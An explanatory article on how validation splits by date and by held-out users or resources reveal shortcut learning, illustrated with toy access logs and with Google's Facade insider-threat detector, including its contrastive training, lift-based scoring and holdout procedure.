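# Validating models on later dates and on unseen users and resources, and how this exposes shortcut learning

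## How the choice of validation data decides what a score means

Model validation estimates how well a model will do on data it has not met in training. The usual method is to train the model on part of the available data and score it on the rest. Many models work on records of events, such as an employee opening a document, a nurse noting a patient's pulse, or a hard drive reporting its temperature. These records have an order in time, and the same people and things appear in them repeatedly. If the same employees and days appear in both training and validation, a model can score well by recognising them. Validating only on events from later dates that involve users or resources absent from training removes much of that opportunity.

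Google chooses the settings this way for Facade, a system that has searched the company's access logs since 2018 for insider threats, meaning employees who abuse their access or whose accounts an outsider has taken over. In the terms of *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024), a principal is a human identity (a user), a resource is anything a principal can access, and an event is one principal accessing one resource at one moment. The word "entity" covers both users and resources, and in other fields it covers patients, loans, proteins, or whatever else the events belong to.

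### Ten events, divided four ways

Suppose a small firm has three users, four files and an access log that runs from Monday to Thursday. The last four columns of the table show four ways of dividing the log, where T marks a training event, V a validation event, and a dash an unused event.

| Event | Day | User | File | Random | By date | By user | By both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mon | Ana | budget | T | T | T | T |
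| 2 | Mon | Ben | design | T | T | T | T |
| 3 | Tue | Ana | budget | V | T | T | T |
| 4 | Tue | Chloe | payroll | T | T | V | – |
| 5 | Wed | Ben | payroll | T | T | T | T |
| 6 | Wed | Ana | roadmap | V | T | T | T |
| 7 | Thu | Ana | budget | T | V | T | – |
| 8 | Thu | Ben | roadmap | T | V | T | – |
| 9 | Thu | Chloe | budget | V | V | V | V |
| 10 | Thu | Chloe | roadmap | T | V | V | V |

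A random split assigns each event to training or validation by chance. Here event 3 is in validation, but the same user and file appear together in training on Monday and Thursday, so a model that only memorizes user-file pairs will get it right. The overlap is less direct for events 6 and 9, but their users, files and days all appear in training too. The score measures how well the model fills gaps in a log it has mostly trained on, which the firm doesn't need it to do.

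A temporal holdout trains on everything before a cut and validates on everything after it. With the cut at Wednesday night, the training data includes Ana, Ben, Chloe and all four files, but nothing from Thursday. The score therefore measures how well the model works for known users on the next day. Event 7 is still easy because Ana opens the budget again. The same overlap occurs in large datasets. Hendel (2026), in *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, found that 95% of the hard drives in one dataset and 75% of the loans in another had records on both sides of a date cut.

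An entity holdout removes every event of some chosen entities from training and validates on those entities. The Facade paper calls this "spatial" splitting. In the table, the chosen entity is Chloe. The training data includes none of Chloe's events but covers every day of the log, so when the model scores Chloe's visit to the payroll file on Tuesday, it has already been trained on Ben opening the same file on Wednesday. The score therefore measures how well the model works for new users in the period covered by the training data.

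Splitting by both date and user tests the model on "new users tomorrow", but leaves only five events for training and two for validation. Event 4 involves Chloe, so it cannot go into training, and it is too early for validation. Events 7 and 8 are too late for training, and they involve only known users, so they cannot be used for validation either.

The firm could also hold out a file, such as the roadmap. Thursday would then supply three validation events of different kinds: Ben, a known user, with a new file; Chloe, a new user, with a known file; and Chloe with the roadmap, where both are new. DataSAIL's *Splits*, the documentation of a program that divides datasets of pairs, such as proteins and drugs, describes a stricter split that keeps an event only if both of its members belong to the same part. Under that rule, Chloe's visit to the roadmap would be the only validation event left.

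### Turning predictions into scores

A detector gives each event a number, higher for more suspicious. Suppose it gives Thursday's four harmless events 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6, and the firm's two staged thefts 0.9 and 0.5. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a random theft outranks a random harmless event. There are eight such pairs, and the detector orders all of them correctly except one, where the theft at 0.5 falls below the harmless event at 0.6. The AUC is 7/8, or 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

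Unlike the AUC, the false positive rate depends on the alarm threshold, because it is the share of harmless events that the detector flags. With the threshold at 0.4, the detector catches both thefts but also flags Chloe's visit to the roadmap, one of four harmless events, so the rate is 25%. At 0.7, the rate falls to zero, but the detector misses one theft. Detectors used on real logs need far lower false positive rates than this small example can measure. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that in a company with 10 million events a day, a rate of 0.1% means 10,000 alerts a day. A detector with a high AUC can still produce this many false alerts, because the AUC averages over all the harmless events, while the false alerts come from the few that score highest.

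Both numbers depend on which events are used to calculate them. In *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026) survey systems that recommend products or films from logs of user behaviour. They conclude that a reported score describes a model under a particular splitting protocol, not the model alone.

### What a random split takes for granted

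A random split gives a reliable estimate of a model's performance on future events if events are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Independent means one event gives no information about another, and identically distributed means all events come from the same unchanging source. If both conditions hold, validating on a random tenth of the log is as good as validating on the same number of events from next month.

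Events in an access log are neither independent nor identically distributed. People return to the same resources, so one event can help predict another. Ana opens the budget three times in four days, and seeing one of those events makes the others easy to guess. What people work on also changes over time. Nobody opens the roadmap before Wednesday, but it accounts for three of the last five events.

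*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) uses four imaginary people to show how repeated recordings of the same person can inflate a score. Two are healthy and walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second; two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Walking speed alone is a poor guide to who is ill, and a model tested on people outside its training data is roughly 50% accurate. If each person is recorded ten times and the recordings are split at random, the training set contains close matches for every test recording, with the same speed and diagnosis. Accuracy then rises to 100% because the model recognises each person by their speed instead of detecting the disease.

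The same paper reports a real case in which a model used phone sensor data to identify activities such as sitting, walking and climbing stairs. Under a random split, the error was about 2%, even with data from only two people. When the test people were absent from training, the error was 27% with two people and about 7% with thirty. To check which figure was right, Saeb and colleagues also simulated patients, which let them compute the true error on new ones. The split by person gave an error close to the true one, and the random split gave a much lower one. The gap between the two splits narrowed as the number of people grew, because individuals are harder to recognise among more people.

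A random split seems to inflate some models' scores more than others', which makes it unreliable for picking the best model. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) reports 112 configurations of a model, each trained under three splits. Median precision (the share of the model's predictions that are right, averaged over classes) was 0.992 under the random split, 0.797 on new devices and 0.532 on new people. The ranking of configurations under the random split correlated at only about 0.3 with the ranking on new devices or on new people, while those two rankings correlated at 0.89 with each other. Among the 83 configurations that did best under the random split, those with higher random-split scores tended to do worse on new devices and people.

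The evidence on drift is more mixed. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, compared random splits with splits that train on the past and test on the future, with equal amounts of training data. On 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, the random split raised AUC by 0.023 on average, but AUC rose on only a little over half of them. On 92 series of currency prices, used as a control because past prices should not help prediction, the difference was close to zero. So a random split across dates inflates the score when the process that generates the data is changing, but may not otherwise.

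Repeating the random split many times and averaging the results makes the score steadier. But Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) note in *Model validation in machine learning* that a steady estimate can still measure the wrong quantity, because each person's signals remain in both the training and validation data in every split.

### Shortcuts, and three things that resemble them

The model's use of the familiar names and days is an example of shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term to deep learning. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions, such as real use. Its best-known example is a model that recognises cows in photographs but fails when the cow is on a beach. The model had learned to detect grass, because most cows in its training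 pictures stood on it.

Definitions still vary. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) sets this one beside a causal one, under which a shortcut is any feature whose link to the answer is not causal. A version that fits access logs well comes from *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. With $y$ for the correct answer and $\perp$ for "carries no information about", the spurious part satisfies

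$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in use}.$$

Once the core part is known, the spurious part still helps prediction in training but no longer helps in use. For the firm, the core part might be a user's job and colleagues, and the spurious part the username. The name "Ana" helps predict who opens the budget, even when Ana's job is known. The name of an employee who joins next month doesn't help, because it wasn't in the training data. But if the detector will only ever score Ana, Ben and Chloe, their names remain useful and, by this definition, are not a shortcut.

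Ordinary overfitting is different because a random split already catches it. In the scheme of Geirhos and colleagues, an overfitted rule works on the training data and fails on a random test set, a shortcut passes the random test set and fails on data that differ systematically, and the intended rule passes both. (Kantchelian and colleagues do call shortcut learning a form of overfitting, but they mean overfitting to the training objective, which is a wider sense of the word.)

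Leakage is a fault in the test that gives the model information it would not have in use, as when the random split trains it on Thursday's log before it scores Tuesday's. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found that leakage had affected 294 papers in 17 fields. How much a leak raises the score depends on whether the model can use the leaked information. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, copied a fifth of the test rows into the training data, a cruder version of what happens to event 3. The AUC rose by 2.55 percentage points for random forests, which can isolate single rows, and by 0.65 for logistic regression, which mostly cannot. A model can learn a shortcut without any leakage, such as using grass to identify cows, because cows really do often stand on grass.

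Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. It can occur without any fault in the model or the test. For example, the firm's sudden interest in the roadmap is a shift that could lower the score of a detector that has learned exactly what it should. Shift can also expose a shortcut, as the beach does for the cow detector. A drop in score on later dates or new users could therefore come from a shortcut or from shift alone, and the drop is not enough to determine which.

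### Matching the split to the use

Saeb and colleagues' rule is that validation data should differ from the training data in the same way as the data the model will meet in use. A model that will diagnose new patients should be tested on new patients, one that will follow known patients over time should be tested on their later records, and one that will move to another clinic should be tested on clinics it has not seen. Baygin and colleagues recommend deciding what will be new in use before choosing the split. Kapoor and Narayanan apply the same idea to leakage. They do not count people shared between training and test data as a leak if the claim is about those same people.

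So no split is right for every purpose, and *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) reaches the same conclusion after reviewing a wide literature. A firm that never hires needs the score for known users on later dates, and holding out Chloe would make its detector look worse than it is. A firm with many new employees also needs the score for new users. The random split is hard to defend for either firm. In ecology, where records close together in space or time resemble each other, *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* (Roberts, 2017) found that holding out whole blocks was nearly always more appropriate than random splitting when the goal was to predict new data.

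Max Little, who reviewed the paper by Saeb and colleagues, objects to the rule of splitting by person in Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*. Little argues that records can cluster by person and still be i.i.d. draws from a mixture of people. In that case a random split is sound, and holding out a whole person creates a difference between the training and test data that is not present in the full data. The model may then fail because the training data lack an essential part of the pattern. If Chloe were the firm's only accountant, a detector trained without her events would have no examples of an accountant's activity, and its poor score would have little to do with shortcuts. This is a fair warning about small datasets, but it justifies random splitting only if future data come from the same people as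 past data, and a test on new users does not assume that.

Little's other objection is harder to answer. If all the healthy people in a study are younger than all the sick ones, a model can detect age instead of illness. Holding out people will not reveal this, because the held-out people show the same pattern. An entity holdout exposes only shortcuts that stop working on new entities. Little advises running both the random split and the split by person, treating an unexpected gap between their scores as a sign that the model may be using identity, and then looking for the cause in the data and removing it there.

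## How Google's insider-threat detector describes users and files it has never seen

Testing a model on users and files held out of training only works if the model can score them. Many models can't, because they store a separate list of learned numbers for each user and file, and have no list for new ones. Facade instead describes a file by the people who have opened it, and a person by the people they work with. The description of a new file or employee therefore consists mostly of people who appeared in the training data.

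Kantchelian and colleagues presented Facade at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026, eight years after Google began using it. Facade covers documents, database tables, and requests to internal websites and services. It scans billions of events a day, according to *FACADE High-Precision Insider Threat Detection Using Contrastive Learning* (Kantchelian, Bursztein and Neo, 2025), a conference talk that accompanied the release of an open-source version.

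Facade's design imitates a security analyst. To judge whether someone had a reason to open a sensitive file, an analyst would look at that person's role, team and projects, and at who else uses the file. Facade therefore depends on the assumption that rogue employees and hijacked accounts do things that are unusual for people in the same role.

### Two networks and a distance

Facade splits each event into a context, which describes the user, and an action, which describes the resource. One neural network turns the context into an embedding, and another does the same for the action. (Documents, tables and web requests each have their own action network, but their embeddings are comparable.) The networks scale every embedding to length 1, and the anomaly score is the cosine distance between the two:

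$$f(a,c) = 1 - E_A(a)\cdot E_C(c)$$

Here $a$ is the action, $c$ is the context, and $E_A$ and $E_C$ are the two networks. The dot product multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the results. Because the embeddings contain no negative numbers, the score runs from 0, when the embeddings point the same way, to 1, when they are perpendicular. If a user's embedding is (1, 0), a file at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.2 and a file at (0, 1) scores 1.

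Recommender systems use the same two-part design to match people with videos or products, but they look for the closest pairs, while Facade looks for the most distant ones.

### Training on mismatched pairs

Google has very few recorded insider attacks to train on, and the next attack will probably involve different people and targets. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore train Facade only on ordinary activity, using a method they call positive sampling. In their example, a log contains two events, one by Alice and one by Bob. Each event pairs a user's context with that user's action, and they label these real pairs normal. They then swap the actions to create two more pairs, Alice's context with Bob's action and Bob's context with Alice's action, and label these anomalous. The networks learn to give the anomalous pairs higher scores than the real ones.

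The name comes from negative sampling, a technique for learning word meanings in which the real pairs form the positive class. Facade reverses the labels, so anomalies are the positive class.

A year of Google's logs contains about 10 trillion events. About 10 billion remain after the engineers keep one access per user and resource in each two-hour period and drop some other events. Every possible swap would produce around $10^{20}$ pairs, so training draws ten swapped pairs at random for each real one. This adds little computation, because the networks have already embedded every event in the batch and the program only has to compare the embeddings in a different order.

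Some of the labels are bound to be wrong. If Alice and Bob do the same job on the same team, Bob could easily have opened Alice's file, so the swapped pair isn't anomalous. The log may also contain real attacks, which the method labels normal. Kantchelian and colleagues added more of both kinds of error, then tested whether the model could still detect attacks simulated by volunteers. When real pairs made up as much as 5% of the "anomalous" examples, detection didn't suffer and even seemed to improve. Mismatched pairs among the "normal" examples did more harm. Detection fell as their share grew, although some attacks still stood out while it was below 1%.

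### What the score ranks

Positive sampling may look arbitrary, since nobody at Google picks actions out of a hat. Kantchelian and colleagues show, however, that under certain conditions it leads to a ranking with a clear meaning. The best possible model ranks pairs by a quantity called lift, with the lowest lift getting the highest anomaly score:

$$\text{lift}(a,c) = \frac{P(a,c)}{P(a)\,P(c)}, \qquad f(a,c) < f(a',c') \iff \text{lift}(a,c) > \text{lift}(a',c')$$

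$P(a,c)$ is the share of events that combine action $a$ with context $c$, while $P(a)$ is the share that involve action $a$ and $P(c)$ is the share that involve context $c$. Lift therefore compares how often a combination occurs with how often it would occur if actions and contexts were independent.

Suppose that a company's log contains 100 events, involving two kinds of employee and two files:

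| | Payroll file | Design file | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Engineers | 12 | 78 | 90 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Accountants make up 10% of the events and the payroll file 20%, so by chance they would appear together in 2% of events. They actually appear together in 8%, a lift of 4. The lift is 0.78/0.72, or about 1.08, for engineers and the design file, 0.12/0.18, or about 0.67, for engineers and the payroll file, and 0.02/0.08, or 0.25, for accountants and the design file. The most suspicious event is therefore an accountant opening the design file, followed by an engineer opening the payroll file. Ranking by frequency would instead treat an accountant opening the payroll file as more suspicious than an engineer opening it, because it happened less often, even though it is the most ordinary combination in the table.

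The result follows from how often each pair appears under each label. A pair turns up among the real events at rate $P(a,c)$ and among the swapped ones at rate $P(a)P(c)$. If $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong score, the best score $x$ for that pair minimises

$$P(a,c)\,\ell(-x) + P(a)P(c)\,\ell(x).$$

The first term lowers the score and the second raises it. With the common logistic penalty, $\ell(t) = \ln(1+e^{-t})$, the two balance at $x = -\ln(\text{lift})$. The four combinations above then score 1.39 (accountants, design), 0.41 (engineers, payroll), −0.08 (engineers, design) and −1.39 (accountants, payroll). Drawing ten swapped pairs for each real one adds the same constant to every score, so their order doesn't change. In theory, the mislabelled pairs from Alice and Bob's team still get low scores, because their combinations are also common among the real events.

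The theorem assumes a limited number of distinct actions and contexts, a model that can give every pair its own score, and enough data to reveal the true frequencies. Facade meets none of these conditions exactly. Its penalty also differs from the theorem's because it compares the scores of real and swapped pairs with each other, but Kantchelian and colleagues say a similar result holds for smooth penalties of that kind. It seems best to treat lift as the target of training, which a finite model will only approximate.

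Even a perfect ranking by lift would miss some thefts. An engineer who steals the designs for their own project opens files that engineers on that project always open, so the lift is high and the score is low. Kantchelian and colleagues name this as Facade's main limitation, and Google relies on other defences against it. Lift also depends on what the descriptions of users and resources contain. If both contain the username, the model can recognise a real pair just by matching the names, and validation has to catch this kind of shortcut.

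### Why a separate vector for every file fails

The networks take numbers as input. The simplest way to supply them is an embedding table, which gives each identifier its own row of numbers. Training adjusts a row whenever its identifier comes up. A file created after training has no row, or one that still holds its random starting values.

Recommender systems have the same problem with new products. In *Keeping the Index Open*, Rogers, Li and colleagues (2026) call such a system a closed index because a new item can enter it only through retraining, however much is known about the item. In the public log of searches and recommendations they studied, 38.6% of the items displayed in search results during one week had never been shown or visited before. In *Enhancing Embedding Representation Stability in Recommendation Systems with Semantic ID*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) report even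 faster turnover at Meta, where new advertisements replace half of those in circulation within six days.

Google's training data covers about 100 million distinct resources, and employees keep creating more. Building Facade's training set takes a couple of days and training the model takes a few more hours, so even constant retraining would miss documents created that morning.

### Describing files by their readers and people by their colleagues

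Facade describes a resource by the set of users who have accessed it, each weighted by their share of the accesses. The description leaves out the resource's content, the times of the accesses, and whether people viewed, edited or shared it. It changes with every new access, so it stays current when a file passes from one team to another.

The description of a user consists mainly of four sets of colleagues:

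| Colleagues | How Facade sets the weights |
|---|---|
| People in the same meetings | Higher for more shared meetings, lower for larger meetings; private meetings don't count |
| People who review each other's code | Higher for frequent and recent reviews |
| People under the same management | Full weight for a shared manager, half for sharing only the manager's manager |
| People in the same cost centre | Equal for everyone |

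Finally, the description includes the user's job family, such as engineering or finance, and roughly how long they have worked at the company. Google refreshes all of this daily and leaves out the user's name, so someone who changes teams gets a new description within a day or so, without any retraining.

This method moves the problem of unknown identifiers from resources to people, because the networks still have to learn what each colleague's username stands for. People are easier to keep up with because they come and go far more slowly than documents. The training data contains between 100,000 and 10 million people (Google keeps the exact number secret). A description becomes less useful as more of the names in it postdate the training data. If only new employees had opened a file, its description would help the model little more than that of a file with no history.

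A new file, the roadmap, appears in the log of the small firm from the previous section on Wednesday, when Ana opens it. It has no history yet. When Ben opens it on Thursday, Ana has 100% of the weight in its description. When Chloe opens it next, Ana and Ben each have half the weight. By Friday, Ana, Ben and Chloe each have one third.

A new employee, Dana, joins the firm on Friday and has two meetings, one with Ana and one with Ana, Ben and Chloe. If each meeting adds a weight of one divided by its number of participants, including Dana, the first gives Ana 1/2 and the second gives each of the three 1/4. Dana's meeting peers are then 60% Ana, 20% Ben and 20% Chloe. Dana's manager, cost centre and job family come from the firm's staff records. Dana has reviewed no code yet, so the code-review set is empty.

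Now Dana opens the roadmap. We can follow the calculation by hand if we replace the two trained networks with a simple average, use only the meeting peers, and suppose that training has placed Ana and Chloe at (1, 0) and Ben at (0, 1). Dana's description averages to (0.8, 0.2) and the roadmap's to (0.67, 0.33). These point in nearly the same direction, so the cosine distance is only about 0.02. If Dana opened the design file instead, which only Ben has used, the distance would be about 0.76. The model doesn't need Dana's name for this, and it uses the roadmap's identifier only to collect the file's history.

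An employee planning a theft could try to influence these descriptions by arranging meetings with people who use the target file, or by opening the file repeatedly until it looks routine. Kantchelian and colleagues reply that odd meetings are visible to everyone and might raise questions, and that the first access would still get a high anomaly score.

### From events to people, and the events left out

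Google's analysts would have to review thousands of events a day if they worked through the highest scores one by one. Two further steps shorten the list. The first discards a high-scoring event if other people with similar colleagues did something similar at about the same time, because a shared task is more likely than several compromised accounts. The second groups each person's remaining actions by the similarity of their embeddings and adds up the highest score from each group. For example, if loading one internal page triggers 50 near-identical requests that each score 0.9, and the same person has one unrelated event at 0.4, the total is 1.3 instead of the 45.4 that a plain sum would give.

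At an earlier stage, Google removes the first access to each resource from the data, because the resource has no history to compare with. It also removes resources that more than 2,000 people use in a day, which it considers of little interest for security. Neither step seems to hurt theft detection much, since valuable documents usually have some readers but rarely thousands, although the detector would miss someone opening a confidential file that nobody had opened before.

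Web requests are harder to handle. Facade needs an identifier that always refers to the same thing, and for most internal websites it uses the hostname, the part of a web address that names the site. Harmless and highly sensitive pages on the same site can therefore share one history. For well-known sites the engineers use something more precise, such as the ticket number in the bug-reporting system. Facade still works better on documents and tables than on web and service requests, and Kantchelian and colleagues suspect that the hostnames may be the reason. In their simulated attacks, discarding events that several people had in common made little difference for documents, but it cut the false positive rate for web and service requests more than twentyfold at the strictest alarm thresholds. Commands that people type into a computer have no obvious identifier.

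### Other ways to handle unknown identifiers

A simpler approach is to give all unknown users the same vector, such as all zeros or the average of all known users' vectors. Another is hashing, which uses a fixed formula to assign each identifier to one of a limited number of shared vectors. A new file always gets a vector this way, but shares it with unrelated files. *Better Generalization with Semantic IDs* (2023), from Google, reports that random hashing is used throughout recommender systems and that it causes models to learn poorly about new and rarely watched videos.

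Shiao, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Vocabulary Handling in Recommendation Systems*, compared these options on users who first appeared after the training period. They tried each one in three recommendation models on data from Yelp, the music service LastFM and the clothing retailer H&M. Averaging their results over the nine combinations gives the following:

| Vector for an unseen user | Average AUC |
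|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.760 |
| Average of all known users | 0.767 |
| Shared vector, chosen by hashing the identifier | 0.765 |
| Average of the known users with the most similar features | 0.737 |
| Output of a small network that takes the user's features | 0.778 |
| The same, with the hashed identifier as extra input | 0.741 |
| Average of several shared vectors, chosen by the user's features | 0.792 |

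Hashing, the industry's usual choice, did no better than giving everyone the same average vector. Adding the hashed identifier to a network that already had the user's features worsened its performance, probably because an unseen user's hashed identifier is noise. Using features doesn't always help either, since averaging only the most similar known users did worse than averaging all of them. The differences are small partly because all three models also received the users' features directly.

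Zheng and colleagues replaced the random hashes with codes derived from an item's text and images. The first part of the code might stand for food, the second for pizza, and the third for pizza advertisements in a particular language. A new pizza advertisement then shares part of its code with old ones, so the model can apply what it learned from them. On new advertisements, this reduced the prediction error by 0.41% compared with hashing and by 0.33% compared with a separate vector for each advertisement. The system's engineers count 0.02% as significant. For the most popular advertisements, the codes made almost no difference. Codes of this kind could also describe a file that nobody has opened yet, which Facade's histories cannot do. But the system would have to read the file, and Facade is designed to ignore content so that it can treat documents, tables and websites in the same way.

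A third approach keeps the identities but hides them some of the time. *DropoutNet* (Volkovs, Yu and Poutanen, 2017) gave its model a vector summarising each user's and item's past behaviour, along with a description of their content. During training, the behaviour vector was set to zero for a random selection of users and items, so that the model relied on the description alone. A new user's behaviour vector is approximated by averaging the vectors of the items they have chosen so far. A new item's is approximated by averaging the vectors of its users, which is close to how Facade describes files.

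Hiding identities only part of the time lets the model still use them for familiar users, but this doesn't always work well. *Privacy Preserving Inference of Personalized Content for Out of Matrix Users* (2025) found that DropoutNet's averaging step helped with unseen users but significantly reduced accuracy for known ones. Rogers and colleagues ran a strict test on new films, in which methods built for new items, including DropoutNet, placed the right film in their top 20 suggestions at most 12.4% of the time. A model that computes each film's embedding from its features did so 17.2% of the time. On familiar films, however, that model fell 5.2% short of the strongest conventional one, a gap with several causes. *Beyond Covers and Titles* (2026) still drops a learned identity vector at random, so that the model can use identities when they are familiar.

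It is unknown whether having no vectors for familiar files makes Facade less accurate on them, because Kantchelian and colleagues left comparing different descriptions to future work. An insider-threat detector probably gains less from such vectors than a film service does, because its most important cases are people opening files they have never opened before.

### Accounts without colleagues

Many accounts in a company's systems belong to programs rather than people. Programs use service accounts to copy data or run scheduled jobs, and AI agents increasingly have their own accounts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that such accounts outnumber people many times over. Companies usually create them outside the process that records when employees join, move and leave, so a service account has no manager or cost centre in the staff records. It also attends no meetings.

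Kantchelian et al. acknowledge that Facade's descriptions of users don't apply to these accounts. They expect that positive sampling could be adapted to the accounts but leave open how to describe them. The histories of resources seem easier to extend, since a program that opens a file can appear in the file's history just as a person can. Describing the accounts themselves would still require a substitute for the colleagues used to describe people.

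One possible description of an account or process is the kind of program it is labelled as. *ProvAgent* (2026) identifies a running process by its name and a network connection by its port number, which usually indicates the type of service. It then compares the behaviour of each with a library of harmless behaviour recorded for the same identity in a controlled environment. A new copy of a familiar program therefore has a description from the start, but a company's in-house service would first need examples of its own.

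In cloud systems, it can be hard even to tell which account is acting. Users of Amazon's cloud commonly take on a temporary role and then work under that role's name. *Towards Improved Anomaly Detection for Cloud Cybersecurity via Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses access keys and session names to trace their actions back to an account. It also describes cloud services and their operations by the types of security risk they carry, instead of by name. This solves the problem of unfamiliar services if someone has already assessed their risks, but it gives little indication of whether a given account should be using them.

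Another option is to compare each account with its own past. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) does this for people, devices, services, jobs and containers (packaged programs that run in isolation). On their own, these detectors raised far too many alarms. The signals became precise only after the system gave rare ones more weight, added them up for each identity, and passed them along the links between identities. For a service account, these links may be the nearest equivalent to colleagues. But a new account has no past to compare with. Facade's peer sets solve this problem for new employees.

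Good security practice could make this harder. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends credentials that expire within minutes and permissions that cover a single task. An AI agent that follows these rules might never build a history under one identity. A detector would probably have to describe the agent using its task or the person who assigned it.

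## How Google's detector is validated on later dates and held-out entities

Because Facade describes files by their readers and people by their colleagues, it can score files and people that were missing from its training data. Google uses this ability to choose between versions of the model. It trains each version with half of the entities removed, then tests it on later events that involve the removed entities. Kantchelian and colleagues describe the procedure in a short appendix to their paper.

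### Building the split

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a cut-off date, so that the last training event comes before the first validation event.
2. Choose which users and resources to hold out, by applying a fixed formula to each identifier.
3. Drop every training event that involves a held-out user or a held-out resource.
4. Delete the held-out usernames from the remaining training events, where they still appear in the histories of files and in the sets of colleagues.
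5. Validate only on events that involve a held-out user, a held-out resource or both, and describe these using only the usernames that remain.

The formula in step 2 is pseudo-random, meaning its results look random but never change for the same input. For example, a program might turn the string "chloe" into a large number and hold Chloe out if the number is even. Every machine that processes the logs then gets the same result without consulting a shared list, and Chloe stays in the same set each time the engineers rebuild the dataset. But because the result depends only on the string, an employee who changed username might be held out under the old name and not the new one. The model would then train on someone who was supposed to be unseen.

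Step 4 is easy to overlook, but without it, Chloe's name would remain in the history of every file Chloe had opened and in the descriptions of Chloe's colleagues. The networks would learn what the name stands for from those events, so Chloe would not be new to the model in validation.

The table below applies the steps to the small firm's ten events, with the cut at Wednesday night and with Chloe and the roadmap held out. The last column shows who remains in the file's history at the time of each event.

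| Event | Day | User | File | Use | Readers in the history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mon | Ana | budget | Training | None |
| 2 | Mon | Ben | design | Training | None |
| 3 | Tue | Ana | budget | Training | Ana |
| 4 | Tue | Chloe | payroll | Dropped | – |
| 5 | Wed | Ben | payroll | Training | None (Chloe deleted) |
| 6 | Wed | Ana | roadmap | Dropped | – |
| 7 | Thu | Ana | budget | Dropped | – |
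| 8 | Thu | Ben | roadmap | Validation: new file | Ana |
| 9 | Thu | Chloe | budget | Validation: new user | Ana |
| 10 | Thu | Chloe | roadmap | Validation: both new | Ana, Ben |

Event 5 stays in training, but its file no longer has an earlier reader. Facade normally discards events with an empty history, so if the engineers apply that rule after the deletion, they lose events 1, 2 and 5 and have one training event left. Event 6 isn't used in training, but it still supplies the roadmap's history on Thursday. A held-out file can therefore have a much longer history than a truly new file.

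The formula also selects people regardless of whether they are actually new. When Dana joins on Friday and opens the budget, the event counts for validation only if the formula happens to select Dana. If it doesn't, Dana's name can appear in the descriptions of other validation events, even though the model has never trained on that name.

### What the holdout costs

Suppose that the formula holds out a share $p$ of the users and, independently, the same share of the resources. An event stays in training only if both its user and its resource do, which has a probability of $(1-p)^2$. Events after the cut divide in the same proportions:

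$$\underbrace{(1-p)^2}_{\text{both known}} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{new user only}} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{new resource only}} + \underbrace{p^2}_{\text{both new}} = 1$$

| Share held out | Training events kept | New user only | New resource only | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| 30% | 49% | 21% | 21% | 9% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The last three columns give the cells of the validation set as shares of all events after the cut. Holding out half makes the three cells equal but removes three quarters of the training data. Holding out a tenth removes only 19%, but then events in which both members are new make up 1% of the total.

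Kantchelian and colleagues specify only "50% of the entities". The percentages assume that this means half of the users and half of the resources, chosen independently, and that activity is spread fairly evenly. If one account produces a tenth of the log, whether that account is selected shifts all the percentages, although their averages over many random selections stay the same.

On these assumptions, Google would train each candidate on about 2.5 billion of the 10 billion events in its simplified yearly log. A two-week validation period would contain about 380 million events, of which about 290 million would qualify. Holding out only a tenth would leave 8.1 billion events for training and still put nearly 4 million in the smallest cell, plenty to calculate an AUC. So Google doesn't seem to need a 50% holdout to fill the cells. But for a company with 10,000 events in its validation period,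 a 10% holdout would give only about 100 events with both members new, probably from a handful of people.

Besides losing events, deleting half of the usernames removes names from the descriptions of users and files, including those that stay in training. If a file's history lists $k$ people, the chance that all of them disappear is $p^k$. When $p$ is 50%, that is one in two for a file with one reader, one in eight for three readers, and about one in a thousand for ten. Someone with eight close colleagues keeps about four of them. The arrival of real newcomers doesn't remove names from everyone else's descriptions. A low score under Facade's split could therefore come from the unfamiliar users and files, the sparser descriptions, or the smaller training set.

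### Choosing the model's settings

Google uses the split to choose hyperparameters, the settings that engineers fix before training. For Facade, these include the size of the networks and how strongly the training penalty concentrates on ordinary events that get high anomaly scores. A Google service called Vizier automates the search. It proposes a combination of settings, receives the resulting model's AUC on the validation set, and uses it to propose another combination.

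The positive examples for this AUC are swapped pairs, not attacks. Training also uses swapped pairs, but it uses ten for each real pair, while validation uses one. The AUC is therefore the chance that the model scores a mismatched user and resource higher than a real pair. If the validation set shared its users and files with the training set, Vizier would favour any settings that helped the model recognise them. This kind of search probably makes shortcuts more dangerous, because it tries many versions and keeps the one that scores best.

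Even on the right data, AUC isn't an ideal target, because two versions of the detector with the same AUC can differ greatly in the few highest-scoring events that analysts review.

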